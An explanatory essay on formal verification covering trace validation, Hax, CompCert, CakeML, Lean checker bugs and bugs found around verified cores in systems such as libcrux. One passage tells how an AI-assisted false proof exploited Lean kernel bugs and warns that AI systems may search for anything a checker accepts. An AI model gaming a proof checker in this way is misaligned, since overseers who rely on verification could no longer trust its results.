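In trace validation, engineers log the running program's events, and a tool checks whether the model allows each recorded sequence. If the model lets only one task hold a lock at a time, the tool rejects the log "A acquires, B acquires". If the program does not log releases, the tool has to allow for an unlogged release between the two events, and the same log passes. A rejected log can result from a bug in the program, the model or the logging.

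Unlike a refinement proof, trace validation covers only recorded behaviours. It is also only as strict as the model, since a model that allows every behaviour will accept any log.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) used this method on the payment software of a working restaurant. The software keeps the register, card terminal and payment company Finix in agreement. Dubray owns the restaurant and built the system with Anthropic's Claude models, which also wrote the reference model and carried out the audit, so the study was far from independent. The reference model is in TLA+, and each of its operations cites the source lines it represents.

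Dubray recorded traces by capturing the payment state before and after each action. The traces came from 23 scenarios and contained 101 such steps, and the reference model reproduced every step exactly. Removing either of two subtle rules from the model caused the three steps that depended on that rule to fail, and no others, so the test could detect at least these errors.

This comparison covered the software's own state changes. The model of its surroundings, including Finix and the network, had no equivalent test. Model checking the two together found no violation under the basic assumptions, which included lost messages and customers tapping a card during a cancellation. Adding any one of five other kinds of failure produced a violation.

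The audit found seven gaps. The most serious was a race condition that occurs when a member of staff cancels a payment while the request to create it is still on its way to Finix. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, so Finix still creates the payment and the customer can tap a card. If the customer pays, the register shows a cancelled sale and keeps no record from which the software could recover the payment.

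Dubray reproduced three gaps by running the unmodified code against an emulator, a program that imitates Finix. In two of these runs, the software recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid.

The emulator came from the same project as the payment code, however, and shared one of its mistakes, so more emulator traces would not have revealed it. Each payment request carries a unique key, so that repeating a request does not charge the customer twice. Dubray sent the same key twice to Finix's sandbox, a test version of the real service. As expected, the sandbox rejected the repeat, but it put the existing payment's identifier inside a web link, while the code and the emulator were both written to read it from a separate field. The code for recovering from repeated requests could therefore never run against that version of the service. One of the seven gaps depended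 on this code, so Dubray reclassified it from a lost charge to a delay in recording the payment.

The sandbox test covered only this response and did not use a physical terminal. The three reproduced gaps are confirmed faults in how the code handles the emulator's responses, but nobody has reproduced them against Finix itself. One depends on an order of requests that Finix's documentation does not specify.

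The size of the model also mattered, because a model with a single payment attempt cannot show a customer paying twice. When Dubray modelled two attempts, the checker found a double charge in the original software and another that was still possible after the first patch. A second patch prevented the remaining one.

The study also had AI systems derive the rules from about 3,000 lines of source code, and scored the results against the 101 recorded steps. Claude Fable 5 reproduced all of them in each of three formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8% when it wrote a plain function, but 0% when it had to use a particular library, because it copied a coding pattern from the payment software that the library did not accept, and its specifications never ran. These scores measure agreement with the code as run on the emulator, so a model can score perfectly while repeating the code's mistaken assumptions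 about Finix.

### Translating Rust for a prover

Hax translates programs in Rust, a language popular for security-critical software, into the languages of several provers, including F\*, which is used to write programs together with their proofs. The French company Cryspen and Aarhus University developed Hax, and programmers have used it to verify parts of cryptographic libraries. The ordinary Rust compiler separately turns the same source into a binary, so a proof about the F\* version applies to the binary only if both translations preserve the program's meaning.

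The translation changes a program's form considerably. Where the Rust code adds 5 to a variable t, Hax creates a new t equal to the old one plus 5, because variables in the F\* version never change. Loops become functions that pass updated values from one iteration to the next. Ordinary addition becomes an operation that F\* accepts only with a proof that the result fits its integer type.

Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues state in *hax* that they have no formal guarantee that these translations from Rust are correct. Such a guarantee would require formal definitions of Rust and of each target language. Instead, they run the same tests on the Rust program and its translation and compare the results.

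Kobeissi argued in *Verification Facade* (April 2026) that Hax proofs can cover less than they seem to. The paper presents five small cryptographic programs that pass ordinary tests and translate without warnings, but each has a security problem or an essential property that the proof does not cover. According to a summary by Kobeissi's company (Symbolic Software, *The Verification Facade*, 2026), F\* fully accepted three of the programs and rejected the other two.

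The clearest accepted example uses a false assumption. A function should clear one bit of a secret key but sets it instead. The next line tells F\* to assume that the bit is clear, which contradicts the code. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F\* accepts every later claim in the function. The assumption has no effect when the Rust code runs, and signatures made with the key still pass the usual tests. Hax provides this feature deliberately, and reviewers can search for its uses, but a report that "F\* accepted the proof" does not show whether the proof relies on it.

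A second accepted program behaves differently depending on how people compile it. In Rust's debug mode, an addition that is too large stops the program, while in release mode it normally wraps around. The F\* version does not represent wrapping. This omission is harmless if every caller meets the function's precondition, because the numbers then always fit. An unverified caller that breaks the precondition can get a wrong result in release mode with no warning.

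The third uses bit rotation, which moves a number's bits left and puts those that fall off back on the right. Hax's F\* library declared this operation without defining it, so F\* could not prove which bits a rotation produces. The ChaCha20 cipher rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Kobeissi notes that a version rotating by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also pass. This is true for proofs that show only that the program runs without crashing. The wrong version would fail against a specification that required the correct rotations, because F\* could not prove that the results were equal.

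The two rejected programs contain a "while" loop. To prove that a loop ends, F\* needs a whole number that gets smaller with each iteration. If the programmer doesn't supply one, Hax always uses 0, so F\* has to prove that 0 is less than 0. This looks more like an unfinished proof than a false one. A tutorial in Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) shows the same default in Lean, where the proof visibly fails until the programmer supplies a suitable number. The danger is that projects can tell F\* to accept a file without fully checking it, and Symbolic Software says they do this for files with such loops.

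Symbolic Software also found that Hax genuinely verifies simple code with bounded loops and precise specifications. The critique therefore does not undermine every Hax proof, but reviewers need to know which assumptions and unchecked files each proof uses.

Cryspen does not appear to have published a direct reply. Two months before the critique, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) listed Hax, F\* and the Rust compiler among the things that need careful review and testing. The post also discussed bugs in unverified parts of Cryspen's library libcrux.

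Some later changes address the same weaknesses. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) lists a concrete F\* definition of left rotation among May's changes. Hax 0.4 has a new Lean translation based on Aeneas, a tool that starts from a later stage of Rust compilation. Symbolic Software had recommended this approach for some of the deeper problems. The F\* translation still uses the older engine.

Cryspen has also expanded its testing. Its models of Rust's standard library are now written in Rust, so engineers can compare them with the real library. Cryspen's *Core-models* describes tests that must cover every line of these models, apart from a few justified exceptions. Other tests run translated code in Lean to look for errors in the translation and in the remaining hand-written definitions, but there are no such tests for F\* yet. Cryspen says it still needs to evaluate how well this process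 prevents false proofs.

Users can also restrict what they translate. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, cite the critique and limit their work to functions with bounded loops and no side effects. They used AI systems to find some of the proofs, and Lean checked the proofs but not the translation from Rust. When the tools could not translate a function, Klaus and colleagues sometimes simplified it. The theorem is then about the simplified function, and someone still has to show that the production code behaves the same way.

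## From source code to machine code: verified compilers

Ordinary compilers sometimes change a program's meaning, so a proof about its source code may not hold for the binary. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from GCC, the usual C compiler on Linux. The version shipped with Ubuntu 8.04.1 miscompiled a short function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true even with optimisation turned off.

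A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that rules out such errors within a stated scope. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified mostly in Rocq.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert's main theorem concerns semantic preservation. If the compiler turns a source program S into code T without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of T "improves on" one of the behaviours that S allows. Besides externally visible events, observable behaviour here includes whether the program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong". In CompCert's *Module Complements*, which contains the formal statement, T improves on S if it behaves identically or if it replaces going wrong with something more definite. For a source program that never goes wrong, the theorem therefore reduces to refinement:

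Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S).

Going wrong is CompCert's formal version of undefined behaviour, which is any operation whose result the C standard leaves completely open. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds in the 1999 standard, including reading through a null pointer. Compilers may optimise as if these operations never happen. In Google's Native Client, which was meant to run untrusted code safely, a routine rewrite introduced the expression 1<<32 on a machine with 32-bit integers. Because that shift is undefined, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing. CompCert's theorem would not rule out such a result, because it does not cover what a program does after it goes wrong. Someone has to show separately that the source has no undefined behaviour, for example with a static analyser or a proof about the source code.

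The theorem has two other limits. It allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it. C also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, and T needs to match only one of the permitted behaviours.

### How a simulation proof works

CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each closer to assembly. For most of these translations, the proof is a simulation, which shows that the new program can match each execution step of the old one.

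Suppose a source program has two instructions, and the target processor's "add" instruction overwrites one of its inputs. Registers r1, r2 and r3 hold the variables a, b and x.

| Source | Compiled code |
|---|---|
| x = a + b | copy r1 into r3, then add r2 to r3 |
| print x | print r3 |

The proof first defines when a source state matches a compiled state: both programs must be at corresponding points, and each register must hold its variable's current value. If a is 2 and b is 3, the two programs run as follows:

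1. At the start, r1 holds 2 and r2 holds 3, so the states match.
2. The source program sets x to 5. The compiled program takes two steps, which set r3 to 2 and then to 5. The states do not match between those steps, but nothing visible happens there, and they match again afterwards.
3. Both programs print 5.

The general proof shows, for all values, that whenever the states match and the source takes a step, the compiled program can produce the same visible events and reach a matching state. Induction extends this to executions of any length. If an optimisation deletes instructions, the compiled program sometimes takes no step when the source does. The proof must then show that this cannot continue for ever, because otherwise an endless source loop could correspond to a compiled program that has stopped.

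A simulation in this direction shows that the compiled program can do what the source does. Proving the theorem also requires showing that it does nothing else. For a deterministic target, the simulation is sufficient, because the program can respond to given inputs in only one way.

The example also shows how a proof catches a bad optimisation. The compiler could save an instruction by adding r2 directly to r1 and keeping x there. This is correct if the program never reads a again, and the matching condition can then ignore a. If a later instruction prints a, the condition must include a. But r1 now holds 5 instead of 2, so the proof fails.

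Choosing registers well is difficult, so CompCert leaves it to an unverified program and checks the result with a verified one. An incorrect choice causes a compilation error instead of wrong code. This is a form of translation validation, which checks each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct for all inputs.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes another use of CompCert at Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, a generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the C. Before compilation, a separate tool checks that the C contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks whose results it needs in that cycle. The tool shares no source code with the generator, to avoid a fault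 common to both that would hide an error.

### What the theorem leaves out

CompCert's proof covers the translation from a data structure representing a C program to one representing assembly code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the steps before and after this translation and what the proof itself relies on. Some of the problems they list come from a variant of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor.

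| Trusted part | Its job | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the front end | Turn the source text into a typed program | A rare scoping error gave an array three bytes instead of four |
| Expansion of compound instructions | Replace operations such as "copy this block of memory" with real instructions | A faulty register check produced wrong code on four processor families, with no warning |
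| Printing of assembly | Write each instruction as text | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their inputs in the wrong order |
| Assembler and linker | Turn the text into a binary, usually with GCC's or LLVM's tools | None listed |
| Extraction | Turn CompCert's Rocq code into OCaml, which an ordinary compiler then compiles | No known case of wrong compiled code |
| Processor model | Define what instructions do | The KVX model wrongly assumed that certain invalid memory reads return 0 |
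| Rocq | Check the proofs | About one critical bug a year, none known to have affected CompCert |

Parts of the front end, including much of the parser, have proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. Most of the bugs they list were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions, and they blame these on tedious case-by-case code and a lack of systematic tests. They also observe that researchers have given much attention to extraction, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that had caused CompCert to miscompile a program.

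An error in the specification of trusted code can also make a future proof misleading. Some of CompCert's compound instructions used the register that holds a function's return address as temporary storage, but the specification didn't mention that they overwrote it. This seems not to have produced wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in that register at the time. If its developers had later added a common optimisation that leaves the return address there, the compiler would have produced wrong code and every proof would still have passed.

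A verified part can also fail outside the theorem's scope. CompCert's original theorem covered only programs compiled as a single unit. Suppose one file sets a variable x to 1, writes 0 to it through a pointer defined in another file, and prints x + x. Compiled with CompCert 2.4, this program printed 2 instead of 0, because the compiler's analysis of read-only memory was wrong for linked files. Researchers found the error while extending the proof to separately compiled files, and CompCert's developers fixed it. Version 2.7 extended the official theorem to separate compilation.

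The trusted part can also shrink, as Berard and Kreckel showed for the memory-copy expansion, which includes the code behind the register bug in the table. In Chamois-CompCert, a variant of CompCert, a proved step now splits each copy into pieces that the processor can handle, leaving only a simple one-to-one translation to trust. Framatome's signal-routing functions ran 1.64 times as fast on average, or 1.90 times with a small change to the code generator. Framatome had not yet added the improved compiler to its production tools.

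A proof about C source code extends to the machine code CompCert generates only if that proof and CompCert's own correctness proof agree on what C means. Gernot Heiser, who led seL4's design, gave this requirement as a reason to validate GCC's output for seL4 instead of switching to CompCert.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program had to have exactly one correct result, or a difference between compilers would not be evidence of a bug. Csmith therefore analysed the code while generating it and added checks to prevent undefined behaviour. Each program printed a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug. They never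 saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" records more than 325 bugs reported to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the basis of the Clang compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Some 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

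Csmith found six silent errors in CompCert's unverified front end. One version used an unsigned comparison, so it treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs produced an offset too large for a PowerPC instruction because CompCert's processor model left out the size limit, but the assembler rejected the code. Csmith also found a few crashes. Leroy then extended the verified part to include the conversions behind the front-end errors. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in the development version.

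CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer opportunities for error. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Csmith also found bugs in the other compilers with optimisation off. The result does not cover all of C, though, because Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation at the time.

Later tests with Csmith showed less difference between verified and unverified compilers. John Regehr, who co-developed Csmith, ran a million programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no errors in CompCert, but he found only one in GCC in the first run and none in GCC or Clang in the second. More recently, Regehr tested a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. After 11 bugs were fixed, he found no miscompilation in about 200,000 programs from Csmith and as many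 from YARPGen, a similar tool.

A compiler that passes these tests may still have many bugs. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026), a compiler engineer describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, including many miscompilations. A similar search of CompCert would test the practical value of its proof better than more Csmith runs.

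In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that it had been qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 civil aircraft, the first time that using a compiler had earned certification credit for critical avionics software.

### CakeML and Thompson's compromised compiler

CompCert's theorem is about functions in Rocq, but the compiler that people run is a binary. An unverified extractor and an ordinary OCaml compiler lie between the two. CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, avoids both by compiling itself inside a proof assistant called HOL4:

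1. Its developers define the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, and prove that its output preserves the meaning of its input.
2. A tool turns this function into a CakeML program P and proves that P computes compile.
3. HOL4 works out compile(P) by logical steps. The result is a theorem, compile(P) = B, where B is a particular sequence of machine-code bytes.
4. By the first theorem, B behaves like P, and P computes compile. Running B therefore computes the verified function.

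The theorem still depends on HOL4, the processor model, and the code that loads the program and connects it to the operating system. Another project has run CakeML programs on a verified processor. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly is always safer than extraction. Direct generation removes a lot of trusted code, but instruction models and calling conventions are hard to get right, and OCaml's widely used compiler has had far more testing in these areas.

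Self-compilation is also relevant to an attack that Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker changes a C compiler so that it inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original source code. Anyone who then uses the infected binary to rebuild the compiler gets another infected binary, even though the source contains no trace of the attack.

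A proof about a compiler's source does not prevent this. If a compromised OCaml compiler built CompCert, the resulting binary might not compute the function in the proof. CakeML's theorem identifies the exact bytes, and no earlier compiler translates P to produce them. But a compiler also built HOL4, and if that compiler was compromised, it could make HOL4 accept a false theorem or change the bytes as it saves them. The theorem makes such an attack easier to expose, because others can repeat the calculation on different systems and compare the bytes.

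Diverse double-compiling, which David Wheeler developed, offers a similar check without a correctness proof. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build process is deterministic, the final binary should match one that the suspect compiler produced from its own source. A match is strong evidence that the binary corresponds to the source, unless the second compiler contains the same attack. A match does not show that the source is correct.

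### Properties that compilation can destroy

CompCert's observable behaviour does not include running time, so compiled code can satisfy the theorem and still leak a secret. Suppose a cryptographic program must choose between a and b according to a secret bit. An ordinary "if" can take a different amount of time for each choice, so programmers often write:

```
r = b ^ (mask & (a ^ b))
```

Here ^ is exclusive-or, and the mask is all ones if the secret bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The result is a if the bit is 1 and b if it is 0, and the program executes the same operations either way. A compiler may recognise the pattern and replace it with a branch. The output is still correct for every input, but someone who measures the running time may learn the secret. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of PQShield showed that Clang could do this to the reference code for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed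 to resist quantum computers. He used the timing differences to recover a secret key.

Cryptographers usually define "constant time" in terms of what a program leaks. Let Leak(P, p, s) be the sequence of branches and memory addresses that program P uses with public input p and secret s. P is constant-time if, for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′,

Leak(P, p, s) = Leak(P, p, s′).

The constant-time property compares two runs of a program and covers the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed, which CompCert's theorem ignores. A proof that a compiler preserves this property must also show that the compiled program leaks nothing that the source does not. In 2020, Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved this for a modified version of CompCert. Their theorem does not show that a real processor leaks only branches and addresses.

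Compilers can also remove code meant to erase a secret. If a function overwrites a key with zeros before returning and never reads that memory again, an optimiser may delete the write as useless. The program's visible results stay the same, but the key remains in memory.

A safety case also needs separate arguments that the program meets its deadlines and fits in memory. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that wrong instruction timings in CompCert's KVX variant could slow a program down without making its results incorrect. The theorem would still hold, but the slowdown could matter to a control system. CompCert also assumes that memory never runs out.

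### A contradiction from Lean's compiled code

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. A function in Lean has a logical definition for use in proofs, and it can also have a faster compiled version. Nothing forces the two to agree. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a case in which they did not.

The function takes a slice of a string. Given an astronomically large starting position and a length of one byte, the logical definition returns an empty string, because the position is far beyond the end. The compiled code returned the entire original string. With "a truly marvelous proof" as the string, the contradiction takes three steps:

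1. By the logical definition, Lean proves that the slice is empty.
2. By running the compiled code, Lean "proves" that the same slice is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. Lean concludes that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The second step uses native evaluation, a feature for calculations that would take too long to check by logic alone. Lean runs the compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. The kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, correctly verified that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms, but one of the axioms was false. Anyone who used Lean to list the axioms could see that the proof depended on trusting native evaluation, because the list included an axiom for it in addition to Lean's three standard ones.

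Trail of Bits found the disagreement while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and the disagreement itself five days after the report. Lean's September 2026 release notes list both fixes. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) describes an earlier case in which the kernel calculated a number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code calculated it as 1, which also led to a contradiction.

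Avoiding native evaluation protects proofs from these errors, but it does not protect programs. If a Lean program used the faulty function, its proof would apply to the function's logical definition, but users would run the compiled code.

### What independent checkers add

An external checker verifies a finished proof with different code, so it can catch faults in Lean's kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding these faults, because they tend to occur where developers never considered that something could go wrong. However, according to Lean's reference manual, external checkers cannot check proofs that use native evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

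Lean's kernel had faults in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a missing check in the official kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, made that check, but a week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, whose postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof had to exploit both bugs. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied the relevant design from it.

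Lean's August 2026 release notes describe two more logical faults in the kernel. Nanoda rejected both attacks based on one fault, but accepted a false proof based on the other. Lean's developers believe this other fault did not affect Lean4Lean. A separate memory fault affected only checkers that use Lean's own runtime. Several checkers are therefore better than one, but they give less protection than fully independent checkers would, because they can share designs, runtimes and mistakes.

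The danger also depends on where a proof comes from. Monniaux and Boulmé thought CompCert's designers were highly unlikely to exploit a bug in Rocq by accident without review or testing catching it. That argument is weaker for a proof from an AI system that has searched for anything the checker will accept. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that users write the theorem statement themselves, build the proof in isolation and check it with more than one kernel.

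## Unverified code around a verified core

A proof covers only the code it is about, even if it passes several checkers. Most verified programs also contain hand-written code that reads from the network, saves files or passes data to the verified part. The verification boundary separates the code that machine-checked proofs cover from the code that people trust without them. Researchers searching verified systems for bugs have found most of them in code outside this boundary, and several more in specifications and verification tools.

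### IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several machines. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make a group of machines behave like one, using the Paxos and Raft protocols respectively. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which nobody should see an effect without its cause. In each system, the verified code relies on a shim layer, a small amount of code that connects it to the network and the disk. The proofs depend on assumptions about how the shim layer behaves.

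The researchers read the source code, wrote tests and built a tool that duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors from the operating system. They checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for bugs known from unverified systems. They also searched specifically for errors in the distributed protocols. The work took more than eight months.

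"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer, three in the verification tools, two in specifications and none in the protocols. Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

One of these bugs involved the way Verdi's server read requests. Clients sent them over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. A crash could happen like this:

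1. A client sends the request "PUT colour blue".
2. The server asks the operating system for the data that has arrived. So far this is only "PUT col".
3. The shim layer treats these seven characters as a complete request and tries to decode them.
4. Decoding fails, and the server crashes.

The fix is to collect incoming bytes until the whole request has arrived. Verdi's proof could not reveal the error because it assumes that requests are complete.

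Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Before applying an update, a server checked that it had already applied every update on which the new one depended. That check is enough on a reliable network, but Fonseca and colleagues built a test that defeated it:

1. Client A sets "key" to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets "key-effect" to "Reply".
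3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to client C's server. The server has already applied everything this update depends on, so it applies the update again and "key" goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" from "key-effect" but "NA" from "key". It sees the reply without the request that caused it.

The developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties their proof assumes. That is true, but they had run the program over UDP, which lacks those properties.

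The researchers counted one bug under the shim layer even though it was in a function generated from verified code. Verdi's function for listing missing log entries calls itself once per entry. When a machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The bugs in specifications and tools could let a faulty program pass verification, though they did not make the existing servers misbehave. IronFleet's server discards repeated requests so that each takes effect once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers already knew about this omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the property. They added a comment to the code saying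 so.

Two other faults in IronFleet together caused its build tool to report successful verification for any program, even one that asserted "false". The prover came with incompatible libraries and crashed on starting. The build tool read the verifier's error count but stopped reading before the message that the prover had crashed.

The researchers turned their tests into a toolkit called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It runs the shim layer without the verified code, and it checks that the verifier rejects programs it should reject. To look for weak specifications, it disables parts of a program at random and tests whether the rest still verifies. The researchers designed PK around bugs they already knew, so this result does not predict how many new bugs it would find.

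For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols. Most of the rest were in parts that the prototypes lacked, such as management tools. Among the 58 bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, the 12 protocol bugs made up about a fifth. At that rate, about two of 11 implementation bugs would be protocol bugs, so finding none is encouraging but not strong evidence. The researchers also warn against comparing bug counts between such different systems.

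They also concluded that only a small fraction of the trusted computing base had caused the bugs, mostly a few hundred lines next to the verified code. This result partly reflects the study's scope, which excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware.

### HACL\* and libcrux

Cryptographic libraries provide evidence from longer and wider use. HACL\*, a verified library that Firefox and Linux have adopted, dates from 2017. Bhargavan, who helped develop it, describes 245,000 lines of verified F\* that generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, about 1% of the code, connect the library to different platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unverified C, for example in code that handles the order of bytes in a number. Bhargavan gives no exact count of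 these errors, but they tended to appear on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, combines HACL\* code with Rust programs that its developers verify using Hax. Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use libcrux, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026).

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different public keys from the same starting value on two kinds of ARM computer. Some ARM processors have an instruction for computing SHA-3, a function that reduces data to a short digest. For processors without it, libcrux used an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists wrong digests, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures as the results.

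*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code and four were in verified specification or proof code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic software and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. Later versions of the paper call Cryspen "CE Labs".

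A byte-order mismatch in unverified code caused decryption failures in Signal. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes several other bugs in such code, including one in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key. The library used a 32-bit counter to keep nonces from repeating, but its overflow check tested for a value that a 32-bit number cannot reach. In the release version, the counter would return to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages and start reusing nonces, as in the attack on WPA2.

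In another bug, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error when it received a corrupted message, but the unverified wrapper around it stopped the whole program. The wrapper contained a line that would have passed the error on, but a programmer had commented it out.

Other findings were less urgent. One flaw removed 5 bits of randomness from a 256-bit key, though Symbolic Software agrees the key is still too strong to guess. Another allowed a second valid form of some signatures, which matters to systems such as Bitcoin that use signatures to identify transactions.

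On 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings, Bhargavan replied for Cryspen. He discussed two bugs, one in the ARM substitute and one in an unverified wrapper, and described libcrux as a young library that still contained unverified code. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

All four findings about specifications and proofs came after this reply. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* presented three of them in direct response to it. They concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

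The simplest is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number x, it multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, programmers do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then discarding the remainder:

- Correct formula: (3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- libcrux specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ

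The number 1,664 is right for compression, which divides by 3,329. For expansion with d = 1 and x = 0, the correct result is 0 (1 / 2, rounded down), but the specification gives 832. With d = 11, both formulas give 0 for x = 0, so Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says that the specification is wrong for every input at the five sizes ML-KEM uses. The Rust program used the correct formula throughout.

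An attempt to prove that the program matched this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build settings made F\* accept the relevant file without checking it, while the project's status page listed the file as fully verified.

The same thing happened with a claim that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. F\* would have rejected it, but the build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that ran them. Bhargavan had written that developers must verify all the code before merging any change, which is hard to reconcile with these settings. The third ML-KEM error left out a mathematical conversion in the encryption specification.

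*Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports the remaining findings, which concern the signature scheme ML-DSA. Two were in unverified code that checks signatures. In one, libcrux should have rejected any signature containing a number of 130,994 or more, but it set the limit at 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. An ordinary signer would not produce a signature that exceeds the correct limit, but a malicious one could, and libcrux would accept it while other libraries rejected it.

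The fourth specification error defined the product of x and y as x times x, so that 3 times 5 would be 9. Symbolic Software argues that every proof that relies on this definition is unsound. The danger seems smaller in practice, because the definition was hidden from F\*, which used separate axioms that describe multiplication correctly. A proof would go wrong only if it also used the hidden definition.

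None of the four errors is known to have made the library compute a wrong result. Bhargavan's statement can therefore be defended if "verified code" means executable code whose proofs F\* had checked. It is not true of everything Cryspen's documentation listed as verified, and users had only the documentation to rely on.

Cryspen merged fixes for the two ML-DSA checks on 4 March and credited Kobeissi. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen filed its own security advisories later that month. Rust tools use these advisories to warn programmers about unsafe versions. According to the same post, Bhargavan told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". Valsorda criticised Kobeissi's conduct but said the nonce problem seemed to be a valid security issue. Cryspen does not appear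 to have published a detailed answer to the four findings about specifications and proofs.

### Documenting and testing the boundary

Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. In his view, Amazon managed them better because it clearly documented the scope of its verification and ran the proofs automatically. Red Sky Alliance's summary of the paper, *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, adds that Amazon keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on each platform.

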